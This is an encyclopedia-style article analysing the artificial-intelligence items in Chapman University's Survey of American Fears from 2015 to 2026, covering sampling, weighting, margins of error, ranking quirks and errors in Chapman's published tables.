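# Artificial intelligence in Chapman University's 2026 Survey of American Fears

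## How the survey measures and ranks fears

The Survey of American Fears is a national poll by Chapman University in California that asks US adults how afraid they are of several dozen things, such as corrupt officials and the illness of a loved one. The twelfth edition ran in April 2026 and was published on 20 October. Two of the ten most widely held fears were about artificial intelligence. The fear that AI will harm the political process ranked third, at 51.9%, and the fear that it will hurt the economy ranked seventh, at 49.7%.

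Chapman ranks fears by the percentage of respondents who chose one of the top two answers on a four-point scale. The American business radio programme Marketplace reported in *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) that no AI fear had reached the top ten before.

### Origin and purpose

Chapman has run the survey every year since 2014 except 2020, when the pandemic prevented it. The team ran the next survey early, in January 2021, to fill part of the gap, and returned to its usual spring dates in 2022. Each edition is called a "wave", so 2025 is Wave 11 and 2026 is Wave 12.

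The Earl Babbie Research Center and the Henley Social Sciences Research Laboratory, both in Chapman's Wilkinson College of Arts, Humanities, and Social Sciences, run the survey together. The sociologist Christopher Bader was lead researcher in 2025, according to Chapman University's *What Americans Fear Most in 2025* (2025). The survey's home page, Chapman University's *What are Americans really afraid of?* (2025), lists his colleagues' specialties, which include responses to disasters (Ann Gordon), election fears (John Compton) and fear of political corruption (Steven Pfaff). Students help to write the questions and analyse the answers.

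Newspapers report the top ten fears, but the team's stated aim is to collect yearly data on everything Americans fear and on the habits, traits and attitudes that go with those fears. So respondents also answer questions about their religion, their votes, the news they watch and how lonely they feel.

### How the 2025 wave worked

Chapman writes the questionnaire and pays an outside firm to recruit respondents. GfK did this for the first three waves, and SSRS has done it since Wave 4, in 2017. The *Survey of American Fears Methods Report* (Rapoport, Kline and Enterline, 2025) describes the 2025 wave in detail.

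SSRS maintains a standing pool of survey takers called the SSRS Opinion Panel. A contractor picks home addresses at random from the US Postal Service's delivery file, and SSRS recruits one adult at each. It recruits some other members by dialling prepaid mobile numbers at random. Pollsters call this a probability-based panel because people are invited by chance and cannot volunteer. Many cheaper online polls rely on volunteers, and there is no way to know what population those volunteers represent.

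For the 2025 wave, SSRS emailed 1,999 English-speaking panel members. It sent a small first batch on 24 March to check that the questionnaire worked, then sent the rest a day later. Four rounds of reminders followed before the survey closed on 8 April. Each email contained a personal link with a built-in password, and everyone who finished received an electronic gift card. The median respondent took 12 minutes, and about seven in ten answered on a phone.

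Of the 1,999 people, 1,021 finished the survey. SSRS then looked for respondents who had not taken it seriously. One question told respondents to pick a particular answer, and another asked about experiences that are impossible or nearly so. The firm also flagged people who rushed, skipped many questions, or gave the same answer to every item in a list. Staff reviewed each flagged case and removed six, which left 1,015.

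Those checks are meant to catch people who are bored or joking. In 2025 and 2026, researchers documented a newer problem for online surveys, which is that language models can fill in questionnaires while passing for people. A recruited panel helps prevent this on a large scale, because a fraudster cannot open a thousand accounts on a panel recruited from postal addresses, and each survey link belongs to one known member. It protects much less against a genuine member who has a chatbot answer the questions and collects the gift card. The 2025 checks would probably miss that, since a chatbot can follow an instruction to tick a given box at least as well as a tired person can.

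Just over half of those invited completed the survey. Counting the people who turned SSRS down when it first tried to recruit them to the panel, the response rate falls to 2%. Because so few people remain, the survey relies heavily on weighting, which means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population.

SSRS weights the responses in stages, starting with each person's odds of getting onto the panel and into the survey. An adult who lives alone is certain to be the one picked at that address, while an adult who shares a home with three others has a one in four chance, so the second person's answers count for more. SSRS then adjusts for people without internet access, since everyone answered online. Finally, it matches the sample to known figures for American adults through a method called raking. It adjusts the weights to match some traits, such as age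 and sex, then others, such as education. Each adjustment slightly disturbs the earlier ones, so SSRS repeats the process until all the traits match at once. The other traits include race, region, home ownership, religion, party and frequency of internet use, and most of the target figures come from a federal household survey. SSRS also caps the largest and smallest weights so that no one person affects the results too much.

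Respondents' internet use matters in a survey that asks about technology. Even after weighting, 92% of the 2025 respondents went online several times a day or more. Weighting can make light users count for more, but it cannot represent people who are never online, because the sample contains none.

### The question and the ranking

The survey uses the same question for most fears, or "items": "How afraid are you of the following?" In 2025, respondents could answer "very afraid", "afraid", "slightly afraid" or "not afraid". For disasters and wars, the question refers to "events", and for crimes, to being a victim. Respondents see the items in groups, mostly in shuffled order. The 2025 survey had one item on AI, about it replacing people in the workforce. The other four items in its group were cyberterrorism, corporate tracking of personal data, government tracking of personal data, and technology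 that the respondent does not understand.

Chapman publishes the share afraid, which is the sum of the "very afraid" and "afraid" responses. For the AI job-replacement item, 23.9% chose "very afraid" and 25.2% chose "afraid", which makes 49.2% after rounding. This figure excludes both the 29.6% who were "slightly afraid" and the 21.2% who were "not afraid". Including the "slightly afraid" responses would have raised it to about 79%.

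The ranking is then a matter of sorting. Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025) runs from corrupt government officials, at 69.1%, downwards. Where the line falls affects the order as well as the size of the numbers. The methods report breaks every item down by answer, so it is possible to sort the 2025 list again by "very afraid" alone, with all respondents in the base:

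| Item, 2025 | Very afraid | Afraid | Share afraid | Place by share afraid | Place by "very afraid" alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt government officials | 40.5% | 28.5% | 69.1% | 1 | 1 |
| Economic or financial collapse | 30.2% | 28.0% | 58.2% | 3 | 3 |
| Cyberterrorism | 24.3% | 31.5% | 55.9% | 4 | 18 |
| Not having enough money for the future | 33.2% | 19.2% | 52.4% | 11 | 2 |

Running short of money is not in the published top ten, but more people were very afraid of it than of anything except corrupt officials. By contrast, many people fear cyberterrorism, but comparatively few fear it strongly.

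A fear's rank also depends on the other fears on the list, which changes from year to year. Respondents rated 85 fears in 2024 (Chapman University, *Chapman Survey of American Fears 2024 Key Findings*, 2024) and "more than 65" in 2025, according to the next year's key findings (Chapman University, 2025). A fear can therefore climb because those above it have fallen or been removed. The share of respondents needed to reach the top ten also varies. It was 52.7% in 2025, so the fear that ranked third in 2026 with 51.9% would have missed the top ten a year earlier.

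Four items in 2025, including unemployment, offered a fifth answer, "doesn't apply to me". Of all 1,015 respondents, 32.3% were afraid or very afraid of being unemployed, but Chapman published 44.6%, which excludes those who chose "doesn't apply". Chapman University's *Chapman Survey of American Fears Wave 10 (2024) and Wave 11 (2025)* (2025) compares that figure with 30.1% for 2024 and reports a rise of 14.5 points. With all respondents included, the rise would have been about two points. The AI job-replacement item did not offer the extra answer, so its percentage covers the whole sample.

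### The margin of error

A different 1,015 people would have given slightly different percentages. The margin of error describes how far a figure would normally stray through the chance of who was in the sample. Suppose that SSRS had drawn its respondents purely at random from the whole adult population and counted each of them equally. For a share *p* among *n* people, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

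The margin of error is largest when opinion is evenly split, so pollsters quote it for *p* = 0.5. With 1,015 people, that gives 1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,015) = 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points.

SSRS reported a margin of error of 3.6 percentage points, rather than the 3.1 expected from a simple random sample of the same size, because the responses were weighted. Unequal weights make estimates less precise. Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, which is *n* times the sum of the squared weights, divided by the square of their sum. It equals 1 if all the weights are the same, and 1.25 if half the sample has a weight of 1.5 and the other half 0.5. In 2025 it was 1.35. The margin of error grows with the square root of the design effect, and 3.1 × √1.35 is 3.6. The 1,015 weighted respondents therefore gave about as much precision as a simple random sample of 750 people.

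For the AI job-replacement item, at 49.2%, the margin of error gives a range of 45.6% to 52.8%. This range accounts only for random sampling error. Rapoport and colleagues point out that question wording, or differences between people who take part and people who don't, can add other errors.

Ranks are less reliable than the percentages they are based on. In 2025, the fourth- and tenth-ranked fears were 3.2 percentage points apart, less than the margin of error on either percentage. The two AI fears of 2026, ranked third and seventh, were 2.2 points apart. Because the same people rated both, the gap between them varies less than a gap between two separate samples would, but a different set of respondents could easily have reversed the order of fears this close together.

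The margin itself has varied from wave to wave. Rapoport and Kline (2022), in *American Fears Survey Methodology Report*, and Rapoport and Kline (2024), in *Survey of American Fears Methods Report*, give the figures for two earlier waves:

| Wave | Invited | Final sample | Design effect | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (2022) | 2,302 | 1,020 | 1.73 | 4.0 points |
| 10 (2024) | 2,223 | 1,008 | 1.69 | 4.0 points |
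| 11 (2025) | 1,999 | 1,015 | 1.35 | 3.6 points |

The samples are nearly the same size, so sample size does not explain the improvement in 2025. In the earlier two waves, SSRS spread its invitations across groups defined by characteristics such as age, education and party. In 2025 it gave panel members with large weights a better chance of an invitation, so the sample needed less correction afterwards. SSRS had also changed how it recruited the panel itself. Until July 2019 it recruited members entirely by random telephone dialling, and then it turned to postal addresses. Comparisons between the survey's early and recent years therefore involve samples built by two firms, and SSRS itself used more than one method.

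The published 2026 sample is 1,221 adults, who answered online in April. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error of 2.8 points, but design effects like those in the table would widen it to between 3.3 and 3.7. A survey that SSRS ran on the same panel in March 2026, described in Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), had 1,031 respondents and a margin of 3.5 points, which suggests that the estimate is roughly right. Even with a margin of 3.3 points, the 51.9% who feared for the political process could represent between 48.6% and 55.2% of American adults, so they may or may not be a majority.

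### What a share afraid leaves out

The share afraid counts people. Someone who lies awake over a danger and someone who finds it frightening only when a questionnaire mentions it can both tick "afraid", and no follow-up question distinguishes them. Respondents also don't report how often they feel the fear or whether it changes what they do.

The share of people afraid of an event doesn't measure how likely the event is. Someone who dreads a nuclear attack but thinks it very unlikely counts toward the share afraid, while someone who takes it for granted that AI will interfere in elections but feels little about it does not. Commenting on the 2025 results, Bader observed that rare and unusual events draw the most media attention, and that people who see them so vividly and so often can come to feel them as daily threats.

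Respondents also rate each item separately and never choose between two. Tangermann's *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI Than a Loved One Getting Cancer* (2026), on the news site Futurism, has a headline that implies they did. The 2026 list shows only that more people chose one of the top two answers for AI and politics than for the serious illness of someone they love. Many of them may have chosen one of those answers for both items, but "very afraid" only for the illness. If asked which of the two they feared more, respondents could well have produced the opposite order.

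Chapman asks respondents only about the fears on that year's questionnaire, so a fear that is not listed cannot appear in the ranking, however many people have it.

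## Fears of hackers, data tracking and robots, 2014 to 2019

In the survey's first six waves, respondents feared the misuse of computers by attackers, thieves, companies and governments far more often than they feared machines. Robots and AI first appeared in Chapman's published lists in 2015, and no item about them, or about computers taking over work, ranked higher than 25th in those years.

### Internet fears in 2014

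The first wave had 1,500 participants, and Chapman ranked their "fears" and "worries" separately. According to Chapman University's *What Americans Fear Most*, the top fear was walking alone at night, followed by identity theft and safety on the internet. The top worry was having one's identity stolen online, with corporate surveillance of internet activity second and government surveillance fourth. The release gave no percentages.

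Chapman University's outline of the 2014 survey questions includes a group of internet-related fears but nothing on robots or AI. The outline gives only examples, so the survey may still have included a minor question about them.

The survey did not use the same four-point scale for every fear question until 2015. Chapman University's *What Americans Fear Most* (2015) warned readers not to compare the 2014 and 2015 results without consulting the researchers, so any trend has to start in 2015.

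### The first items on robots and AI

In the second wave, Chapman University asked 1,541 adults about 88 fears. The full list, *America's Top Fears 2015* (2015), ranks cyberterrorism second at 44.8%, corporate tracking of personal data third at 44.6%, government tracking fifth at 41.4%, identity theft seventh and credit card fraud tenth. Chapman classed the last two as crimes, but thieves often commit both by computer, so up to half of the top ten fears involved computers.

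The news had given people reasons for these fears. Brookings' *Terrifying technology tops list of American fears* (2015) pointed to 629 data breaches in the first ten months of 2015, which had exposed more than 175 million records, and to Edward Snowden's 2013 release of secret documents on government surveillance. In Chapman University's *What do Americans fear* (2015), Bader, the lead researcher, described fears of cyberterrorism, corporate tracking and corrupt officials (the top fear) as connected.

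Chapman put eight items in its technology group that year, and four of them named robots or AI:

| Item, 2015 | Share afraid | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Robots replacing workforce | 28.9% | 25 |
| Trusting artificial intelligence to do work | 25.8% | 34 |
| Robots | 23.9% | 38 |
| Artificial intelligence | 22.2% | 40 (tied) |

"Robots replacing workforce" is the published lists' earliest item about machines taking over people's work. It scored higher than unemployment, at 23.8%. The two fears are different, since a retired person can fear that robots will take other people's jobs.

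Items that named a use or a consequence scored higher than items that named only the technology. "Robots replacing workforce" scored five points higher than "robots", and "trusting artificial intelligence to do work" scored 3.6 points higher than "artificial intelligence". These gaps are modest, but they suggest the share of people afraid depends partly on how much of the danger the question describes. Both AI items in the 2026 top ten also name a harm.

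Chapman also scored each answer from 1 for "not afraid" to 4 for "very afraid" and averaged the scores within each group of fears. Technology averaged 2.07, second only to man-made disasters at 2.15, but a 2 means only "slightly afraid". Technology ranked high mainly because of cyberterrorism and the two tracking items. On average, 43.6% of respondents were afraid of each of these, against 25.2% for each of the four items on robots and AI.

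Some coverage emphasized the fear of robots more. Nextgov's *Americans Are More Afraid of Robots Than Death* (2015) based its headline on a gap of two percentage points, with 23.9% of respondents afraid of robots and 21.9% afraid of dying. Respondents rated the two fears separately.

### McClure's study of "technophobes"

The main academic study of these technology items is *"You're Fired," Says the Robot* (2018), published in *Social Science Computer Review* by Paul McClure, then a doctoral student in sociology at Baylor University. McClure used the answers of all 1,541 respondents in the 2015 wave to see whether people who feared new technology also feared unemployment.

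McClure defined technophobes as people who fear robots, AI and technology that they do not understand. More than a third of the sample fitted this definition, according to Baylor University's *People Afraid of Robots Are Much More Likely to Fear Losing Their Jobs* (2017). That is more than the share who were afraid or very afraid of any one of the three. Only 19.0% were afraid or very afraid of technology they did not understand, so at most 19.0% can have been afraid or very afraid of all three. McClure must therefore have counted people who feared only one or two of the three, or people who were only "slightly afraid", so the figure is not comparable with the shares afraid in Chapman's lists.

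McClure found that technophobes were more likely than other respondents to fear unemployment and financial insecurity. They were also more likely to report anxiety-related problems, which the survey measured by asking about worry, sleep, restlessness, irritability and feelings of dread. McClure told The Baylor Lariat, the university's student newspaper, that the people most afraid of technology were non-white minorities, people with less education, and women.

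Baylor's press release described technophobes as much more likely to be afraid of losing their jobs because of technology. But the paper's summary refers to fear of unemployment in general, which can have other causes, such as an employer struggling or moving abroad. The release also claimed that more than a third of participants feared job-threatening technology more than public speaking, police brutality or romantic rejection. In the sample as a whole, 28.9% were afraid of robots replacing the workforce, almost the same as the 28.4% afraid of public speaking but much higher than the shares afraid of police brutality (15.4%) and romantic rejection (10.4%).

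The study is cross-sectional, meaning that it questioned each person only once, so it can show that two fears tend to occur in the same people but not which came first. Worrying about robots might make people anxious, or anxious people might be quicker to fear robots, unemployment and much else. Insecure, routine jobs might also give some people good reason to fear both automation and poverty. Researchers can adjust for traits that the survey recorded, such as education, but they would have to question the same people again over several years to see whether a new fear of robots was followed by more anxiety. Chapman's survey does not allow this because it draws a new sample for each wave.

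McClure rejected the idea that technophobes were just people who are afraid of everything. This matters because nearly all the fear items use the same scale, so respondents who readily tick "very afraid" raise the correlation between any two of them. Even if technophobes were a distinct group, it would still be unclear what was cause and what was effect.

No one can repeat the study exactly with the next four waves because Chapman dropped the separate items on robots and AI in 2016. It still listed both as examples when it described the technology group that year.

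### From robots to computers, 2016 to 2019

From 2016 the technology group had five items: cyberterrorism, the two kinds of tracking, technology the respondent does not understand, and "computers replacing people in the workforce". The workforce item replaced the one on robots. The figures below give the share of respondents who were afraid, with the rank in brackets.

| Item | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017* | 2018 | 2019 |
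|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberterrorism | – | 44.8% (2) | 30.7% (19) | 39.1% (19) | 52.5% (11) | 59.2% (7) |
| Corporate tracking | – | 44.6% (3) | 28.7% (24) | 36.7% (25) | 46.3% (17) | 52.4% (13) |
| Government tracking | – | 41.4% (5) | 33.1% (14) | 37.4% (24) | 46.0% (18) | 50.0% (17) |
| Identity theft | – | 39.6% (7) | 37.1% (8) | 41.9% (14) | 46.6% (16) | 50.0% (18) |
| Robots (2015) or computers (from 2016) replacing workers | – | 28.9% (25) | 16.6% (67) | 25.3% (42) | 30.7% (48) | 36.8% (40) |
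| Technology I don't understand | – | 19.0% (50) | 15.7% (68) | 14.9% (64) | 17.8% (76) | 21.7% (72) |
| *Top-ten cut-off* | – | 36.9% | 35.5% | 44.9% | 52.9% | 55.7% |

A dash marks a year without comparable figures, and the asterisk marks unweighted data. The figures for 2016 to 2018 come from Chapman University's *America's Top Fears 2016* (2016), *America's Top Fears 2017* (2017) and *The Complete List of Fears, 2018* (2018). The 2019 figures come from *America's Top Fears 2019* (Sheth, 2019).

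The share afraid of machines replacing workers fell by 12.3 points between 2015 and 2016. The new wording may have contributed, since a computer is more familiar than a robot. But fear of cyberterrorism also fell by 14.1 points and fear of corporate tracking by 15.9, although the wording of those items had hardly changed. Whatever lowered those fears may also have lowered fear of machines replacing workers, so it is impossible to isolate the effect of the new wording.

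Bader concluded in Chapman University's *What do Americans Fear Most?* (2016) that the top fears had moved away from "big brother" issues towards health and money. Part of that shift came from new items on the questionnaire. "People I love dying" and "People I love becoming seriously ill" entered the top ten in 2016 but had not been on the 2015 list. The new items cannot explain, however, why the share of people afraid of being tracked fell.

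Almost all the technology fears rose after 2016. By 2019 cyberterrorism, which had ranked second in 2015, was back in the top ten, and more people feared it than feared a mass shooting (47.4%) or a nuclear attack (43.8%). Sheth, a research fellow at Chapman, mistakenly wrote that it had made the top ten for the first time, possibly because Sheth's table of earlier top tens starts in 2016.

Cyberterrorism ranked second among fears in 2015. A larger share of respondents, 52.5%, feared it in 2018, but it missed the top ten because the cut-off had risen so much.

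The share of respondents afraid of computers replacing people more than doubled, from 16.6% in 2016 to 36.8% in 2019. In 2016, 54.8% were "not afraid" of this and 5.4% were "very afraid" (GfK, 2016). By 2019, "not afraid" had fallen to 35.8% and "very afraid" had risen to 14.9% (Rapoport and Berta, 2019, *Methodology Report*). The share who were "slightly afraid" barely changed, from 27.2% to 27.5%.

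Many other fears on the list also rose. The percentage needed to make the top ten went up by 20.2 points over the same three years, the same increase as for the computer item. Sheth concluded that Americans were becoming more afraid in general, though some fears became less common, such as the fear of reptiles, which fell from 33.2% to 25.9%.

The computer item rose relative to other fears, from 67th of 79 in 2016 to 40th of 88 in 2019. But nearly all of that rise came between 2016 and 2017, which is the weakest comparison in the series. A new polling firm drew the 2017 respondents from a different panel, and Chapman published that year's figures unweighted, so some of the rise could be due to differences in the sample.

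The surveys from 2017 to 2019 are easier to compare because SSRS ran all three. Over that period, the share afraid of computers replacing people rose by 11.5 percentage points, but the item stayed near the middle of the list, which suggests that many other fears grew by roughly as much. The 6.1-point rise from 2018 to 2019 is probably more than sampling error. The 2019 survey had a margin of error of 3.8 points, and if the 2018 margin was similar, the margin on the difference between the two years is about 5 points.

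By 2019, slightly more respondents were afraid of computers replacing people (36.8%) than of being unemployed themselves (35.2%). Chapman had not asked directly about AI since 2015, so the survey does not show whether fear of AI itself rose or fell over those four years.

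## Fear of AI replacing workers, 2020 to 2025

In the seventh wave of Chapman's survey, in January 2021, 27.5% of respondents were afraid of "computers replacing people in the workforce", down from 36.8% in 2019. The figure was almost the same in the following wave, at 27.6%, according to Chapman University's *Chapman Survey of American Fears 2020/21 and 2022 Compared* (2022). The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and chatbots came into wide use over the next few years. By 2024 the item referred to AI instead of computers, and 46.8% of respondents were afraid. The figure was 49.2% in 2025.

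The later rise looks steeper because it is measured from a low starting point. The rise to 46.8% is 10.0 points when measured from 2019, about half the rise from 2022. All the main technology fears fell between 2019 and January 2021. Fear of cyberterrorism fell by 8.2 points, fear of corporate tracking by 7.5 and fear of technology that respondents did not understand by 5.8. The pandemic may have drawn attention away from computers, since 57.9% were afraid of a loved one catching the coronavirus. However, a new fear does not by itself lower the percentage for an older one.

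### From "computers" to "AI"

The table below tracks the technology items, with unemployment for comparison and ranks in brackets. The figures from 2022 onwards come from Chapman University's *The Complete List of Fears, 2022* (2022), *The Complete List of Fears 2024* (2024) and *The Complete List of Fears 2025* (2025).

| Item | 2020/21 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers (to 2022) or AI (2024 and 2025) replacing workers | 27.5% | 27.6% (65) | 46.8% (24) | 49.2% (17) |
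| Cyberterrorism | 51.0% | 49.3% (12) | 58.3% (3) | 55.9% (4) |
| Corporate tracking | 44.9% | 47.6% (14) | 48.8% (17, tied) | 50.7% (13, tied) |
| Government tracking | 45.6% | 45.2% (20) | 47.9% (20) | 52.7% (10) |
| Government use of drones | 42.7% | 26.2% (68) | 27.4% (62) | 31.2% (51, tied) |
| Technology I don't understand | 15.9% | 18.7% (78) | 22.2% (69, tied) | 25.9% (57) |
| Being unemployed* | 39.7% | 43.9% (25) | 30.1% (55, tied) | 44.6% (27) |
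| *Top-ten cut-off* | 49.3% | 51.5% | 52.5% | 52.7% |
| *Number of fears listed* | – | 92 | 85 | 67 |

The asterisk marks an item whose percentages are not all comparable, as explained below. The lists for 2022, 2024 and 2025 contain no item on robots, and nothing on AI apart from its effect on the workforce.

The 19.2-point rise between 2022 and 2024 is too large to be explained by sampling error. Each wave had a margin of error of 4.0 points, so the margin for the difference between them is about 5.7 points. The same polling firm conducted both waves.

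Chapman's documents differ on how people answered the 2024 survey. Chapman University's *Corruption, Nuclear Threats and Economic Instability Dominate National Fears in 2024* (2024) describes a web survey, while the university's key findings mention a telephone option for households without internet. Including phone respondents could affect the results for questions about technology, but the effect would be small. If one respondent in twenty had answered by phone, and phone respondents had been 20 points more likely than everyone else to fear AI, they would have raised the overall figure by only one point.

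A general rise in fear does not explain much either, so something specific to AI and jobs must have changed. Between 2016 and 2019, fear of computers replacing people grew along with most other fears on the list. Between 2022 and 2024, however, the top-ten cut-off rose by just one point, fear of corporate tracking by 1.2 points and fear of government tracking by 2.7.

That could be because of the word "AI" or because of what had happened in the world. Both changed between the two surveys, so the published figures cannot separate their effects. The word alone does not seem to have been especially frightening in 2015, when fewer people were afraid of "trusting artificial intelligence to do work" than of robots replacing the workforce. By 2024, "AI" brought to mind products that could write essays and computer code, while "computers" might still have suggested the machines offices had used for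 decades. But people asked about computers in 2024 might also have thought of ChatGPT and been more afraid. To measure the effect of the wording, Chapman would have had to ask half its respondents about computers and the other half about AI in the same year.

One technology item kept the same wording. The share afraid of technology they did not understand rose from 18.7% in 2022 to 25.9% in 2025, which is more than sampling error would explain. Over the same three years, fear of needles rose by 6.3 points, fear of flying by 5.3 and fear of small, enclosed spaces by 3.7. Respondents may have become somewhat readier to call themselves afraid of many things, including unfamiliar technology, so the rise may not reflect unease about AI in particular. A general rise of that size would still leave most of the jump in the AI job-replacement item unexplained.

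### The missing 2024 figure

AI replacing people ranked 24th in Chapman's full 2024 list of fears, at 46.8%. Chapman's table comparing 2024 with 2025 gives 49.2% for 2025 but leaves the 2024 column blank and marks the difference "N/A", so a reader would wrongly conclude that the question was new in 2025.

The item's wording barely changed between the two lists, from "AI Replacing People in the Workforce" in 2024 to "Artificial Intelligence (AI) Replacing People in the Workforce" in 2025. Spelling out the abbreviation might help a few respondents who did not recognise it, but the danger described is the same, so there is little reason to treat these as different questions.

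The most likely explanation is a clerical error in matching the two lists. Chapman's comparison is alphabetical and includes only fears that were on the 2025 list. "AI" and "Artificial Intelligence" appear in different places, so whoever compiled the table could easily have missed that they were the same item. The unmatched 2024 entry would then have been left out, like those for ghosts, germs and the other fears that Chapman did not ask about again.

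Four other items have no 2024 figure in the table. Three of them (becoming disabled, homeless people and homeless tent encampments) are missing from the 2024 list, but the fourth, the collapse of the electrical grid, is on it under the same name, at 48.8%. A change of wording therefore cannot explain all the blanks, and at least one looks like a mistake. Chapman's earlier comparison of 2020/21 with 2022 also contains mistakes, such as recording a rise in fear of a grid collapse from 36.1% to 44.0% as a fall of 7.9 points.

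With the missing figure restored, the share of respondents afraid of AI replacing people rose by 2.4 percentage points between 2024 and 2025. The margin of error on that difference is about 5.4 points, so the true change could have been a larger rise, no change or a small fall.

The climb from 24th to 17th overstates the increase in fear, because many fears had nearly the same score and a small rise was enough to pass several of them. If the share afraid had stayed at 46.8%, AI would still have reached 22nd in 2025, partly because Chapman had dropped the item on the outcome of the next presidential election, which had ranked above it. AI was slightly outside the top quarter of the list in 2024 and roughly at its edge in 2025.

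### Fear of unemployment

Fear of unemployment might also rise if more people expected AI to take their own jobs. Chapman's published figures for fear of "being unemployed" were 43.9% in 2022, 24.9% in 2023, 30.1% in 2024 and 44.6% in 2025, but much of that variation comes from differences in who was counted.

The 2025 figure, unlike the 2024 one, excludes "doesn't apply to me" answers. The 2022 figure probably does too, judging by the item on being unable to pay off college debt, which many people would have considered irrelevant to them. The share afraid of this was 43.0% in 2022, 22.2% in 2024 and 43.1% in 2025. The fear is unlikely to have halved and then returned to almost exactly its earlier level. Chapman's comparison table nevertheless reports a 20.9-point rise between 2024 and 2025, the largest change in the table.

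The unemployment figures can be put on roughly the same footing. The two figures for 2025, 32.3% of the whole sample and 44.6% without the "doesn't apply" answers, imply that about 28% of respondents chose that answer. Assuming that the 2022 figure left out a similar proportion, the share of everyone afraid of unemployment was about 32% that year. The series for the whole sample would then run:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
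|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afraid of being unemployed, all respondents | about 32% (estimate) | 24.9% | 30.1% | 32.3% |

The dip in 2023 was probably real, but much smaller than the 19-point fall in the published figures. Fear of unemployment was about the same in 2025 as in 2022, although the item on machines replacing workers had risen 21.6 points.

The estimate for 2022 is rough, but only a very large error would produce a matching rise. Many respondents seem to have feared what AI would do to other people's work, or to work in general, without becoming more afraid for themselves. The question's wording, "people in the workforce", is consistent with that. Some workers may also have expected AI to replace people eventually but felt safe for the time being. Chapman did not ask when respondents thought it would happen.

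### Cyberterrorism and data tracking

For most of this period, respondents were more afraid of attacks on computers and surveillance through them than of AI taking jobs. In 2022, fear of cyberterrorism was 21.7 points higher than fear of computers replacing workers. By 2025, cyberterrorism led the AI item by only 6.7 points, and corporate tracking led it by 1.5.

The share of respondents who feared cyberterrorism was 49.3% in both 2022 and 2023, but its rank rose from 12th to ninth because other fears had fallen. The share jumped to 58.3% in 2024, and its 2.4-point decline in 2025 was within the margin of error.

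The nine-point jump in 2024 is too large for sampling error to explain, and the published wording was the same apart from a hyphen. Growing awareness of AI could have contributed, since AI tools can help hackers. But the cyberterrorism item does not mention AI, and Chapman's researchers grouped it with fears of war and terrorism, several of which had also risen. Fear of a terrorist attack rose from 16th in 2023 to ninth in 2024, and fear of North Korea using nuclear weapons rose from 12th to eighth. Bader suggested that recent world events had stirred these fears.

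Between 2022 and 2025, fear of government tracking rose by 7.5 points, more than the margin of error on the difference, while fear of corporate tracking rose by 3.1 points, which is within it. Fear of corrupt government officials rose by 7.0 points and fear of government drones by 5.0. These changes fit growing distrust of government better than growing distrust of technology, which would presumably have made people more worried about companies collecting their data too.

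The drone item also shows how much a reference to the government can matter. In January 2021, 42.7% of respondents were afraid of the government using drones within the United States, and a year later 26.2% were. Between the same two waves, fear of corrupt officials fell by 17.5 points and fear of government restrictions on firearms fell by 14.0, while the share afraid of computers replacing people changed by 0.1 points.

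### What the researchers said about AI

Chapman's researchers said little about AI before 2026. Chapman University (2023) announced results on 97 fears and gave the environment, government, the economy, war and natural disasters as example topics. The key findings for 2024 and 2025 include "AI technology" in similar lists, but they do not report or discuss the result of the job-replacement question.

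In 2024 the team instead wrote at length about corruption, the coming presidential election, political violence and climate change. In 2025 it covered homelessness, water pollution, conspiracy theories and crime. It noted that fear of government tracking had risen 4.8 points, "vaulting" from 20th to 10th, but did not mention AI's move from 24th to 17th. The comparison table had no 2024 figure for AI, so anyone relying on it would not have seen the change.

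When the researchers did discuss digital technology, they mostly described it as something that makes people afraid of other things. In the 2024 news release, Bader argued that social media and websites use algorithms to show people what frightens them, so that "people are being fed their fears", and that this was raising the overall level of fear. In the Chapman University findings for 2025, Ed Day, a sociologist on the team, blamed the way people talk about crime for the rise in fear of murder while murders fell, and called the internet "a manipulation highway".

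Bader described the effect of algorithms as the team's belief, and the published results do not test it. A test would at least need to compare people who see different amounts of such material. The argument could also apply to fear of AI, since people read alarming stories about AI online, but neither researcher made that connection.

In the spring of 2025, nearly half of respondents were afraid of AI replacing people in the workforce. This fear ranked 17th, 3.5 percentage points below tenth place. Chapman had not yet asked about fear of AI's effects on politics or on the economy as a whole.

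## The April 2026 survey and its ten greatest fears

In April 2026 Chapman asked for the first time how afraid Americans were of AI harming the political process and of AI hurting the economy, and both fears went straight into the top ten. Ayhan, in *Yapay Zekâ Kaygısı Amerikalıların En Büyük Korkuları Arasına İlk Kez Girdi!*, a Turkish translation of an article from the science news site Phys.org, gives all ten figures:

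| Rank | Fear, 2026 | Share afraid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Corrupt government officials | 61.1% |
| 2 | The US becoming involved in another world war | 58% |
| 3 | AI harming the political process | 51.9% |
| 4 | A loved one becoming seriously ill | 51.8% |
| 5 (tied) | A loved one dying | 50.6% |
| 5 (tied) | Economic or financial collapse | 50.6% |
| 7 | AI hurting the economy | 49.7% |
| 8 | Government tracking of personal data | 48.9% |
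| 9 | Biological warfare | 48.2% |
| 10 | Terrorist attack | 47.3% |

Corruption and world war rank well above the other eight fears. World war is 6.1 percentage points ahead of AI harming the political process, a gap probably too large to be sampling error. Those eight are within 4.6 points of each other, so their order could easily have been different. AI harming the political process ranked above the serious illness of a loved one by 0.1 points, or about one respondent in a sample of 1,221. It is safer to describe the fear about AI as one of eight that roughly half of American adults share than as the third greatest fear in the country.

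Six of the ten fears were also in the top ten in 2025. Biological warfare, terrorist attacks and the two AI fears replaced cyberterrorism, Russia using nuclear weapons and two kinds of water pollution.

### The new questions about AI

The 2026 survey was the first with a dedicated set of questions about AI, in which respondents rated several different harms one by one. News reports described 2026 as the first year in which the survey had separate questions about AI, but in 2015 Chapman had asked about "artificial intelligence" and about trusting it to do work, and the 2025 survey had an item on AI replacing people in the workforce.

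Marketplace named five AI items and gave their approximate places. It quoted the wording of the two in the top ten, "harming the political process" and "hurting the economy", and paraphrased the other three:

| AI item, 2026 | Place in the full list | Asked in 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| Harming the political process | 3rd | No |
| Hurting the economy | 7th | No |
| Hurting the environment | Just below 18th | No |
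| Replacing humans at work | In the top 25 | Yes |
| Harming personal relationships | In the top 25 | No |

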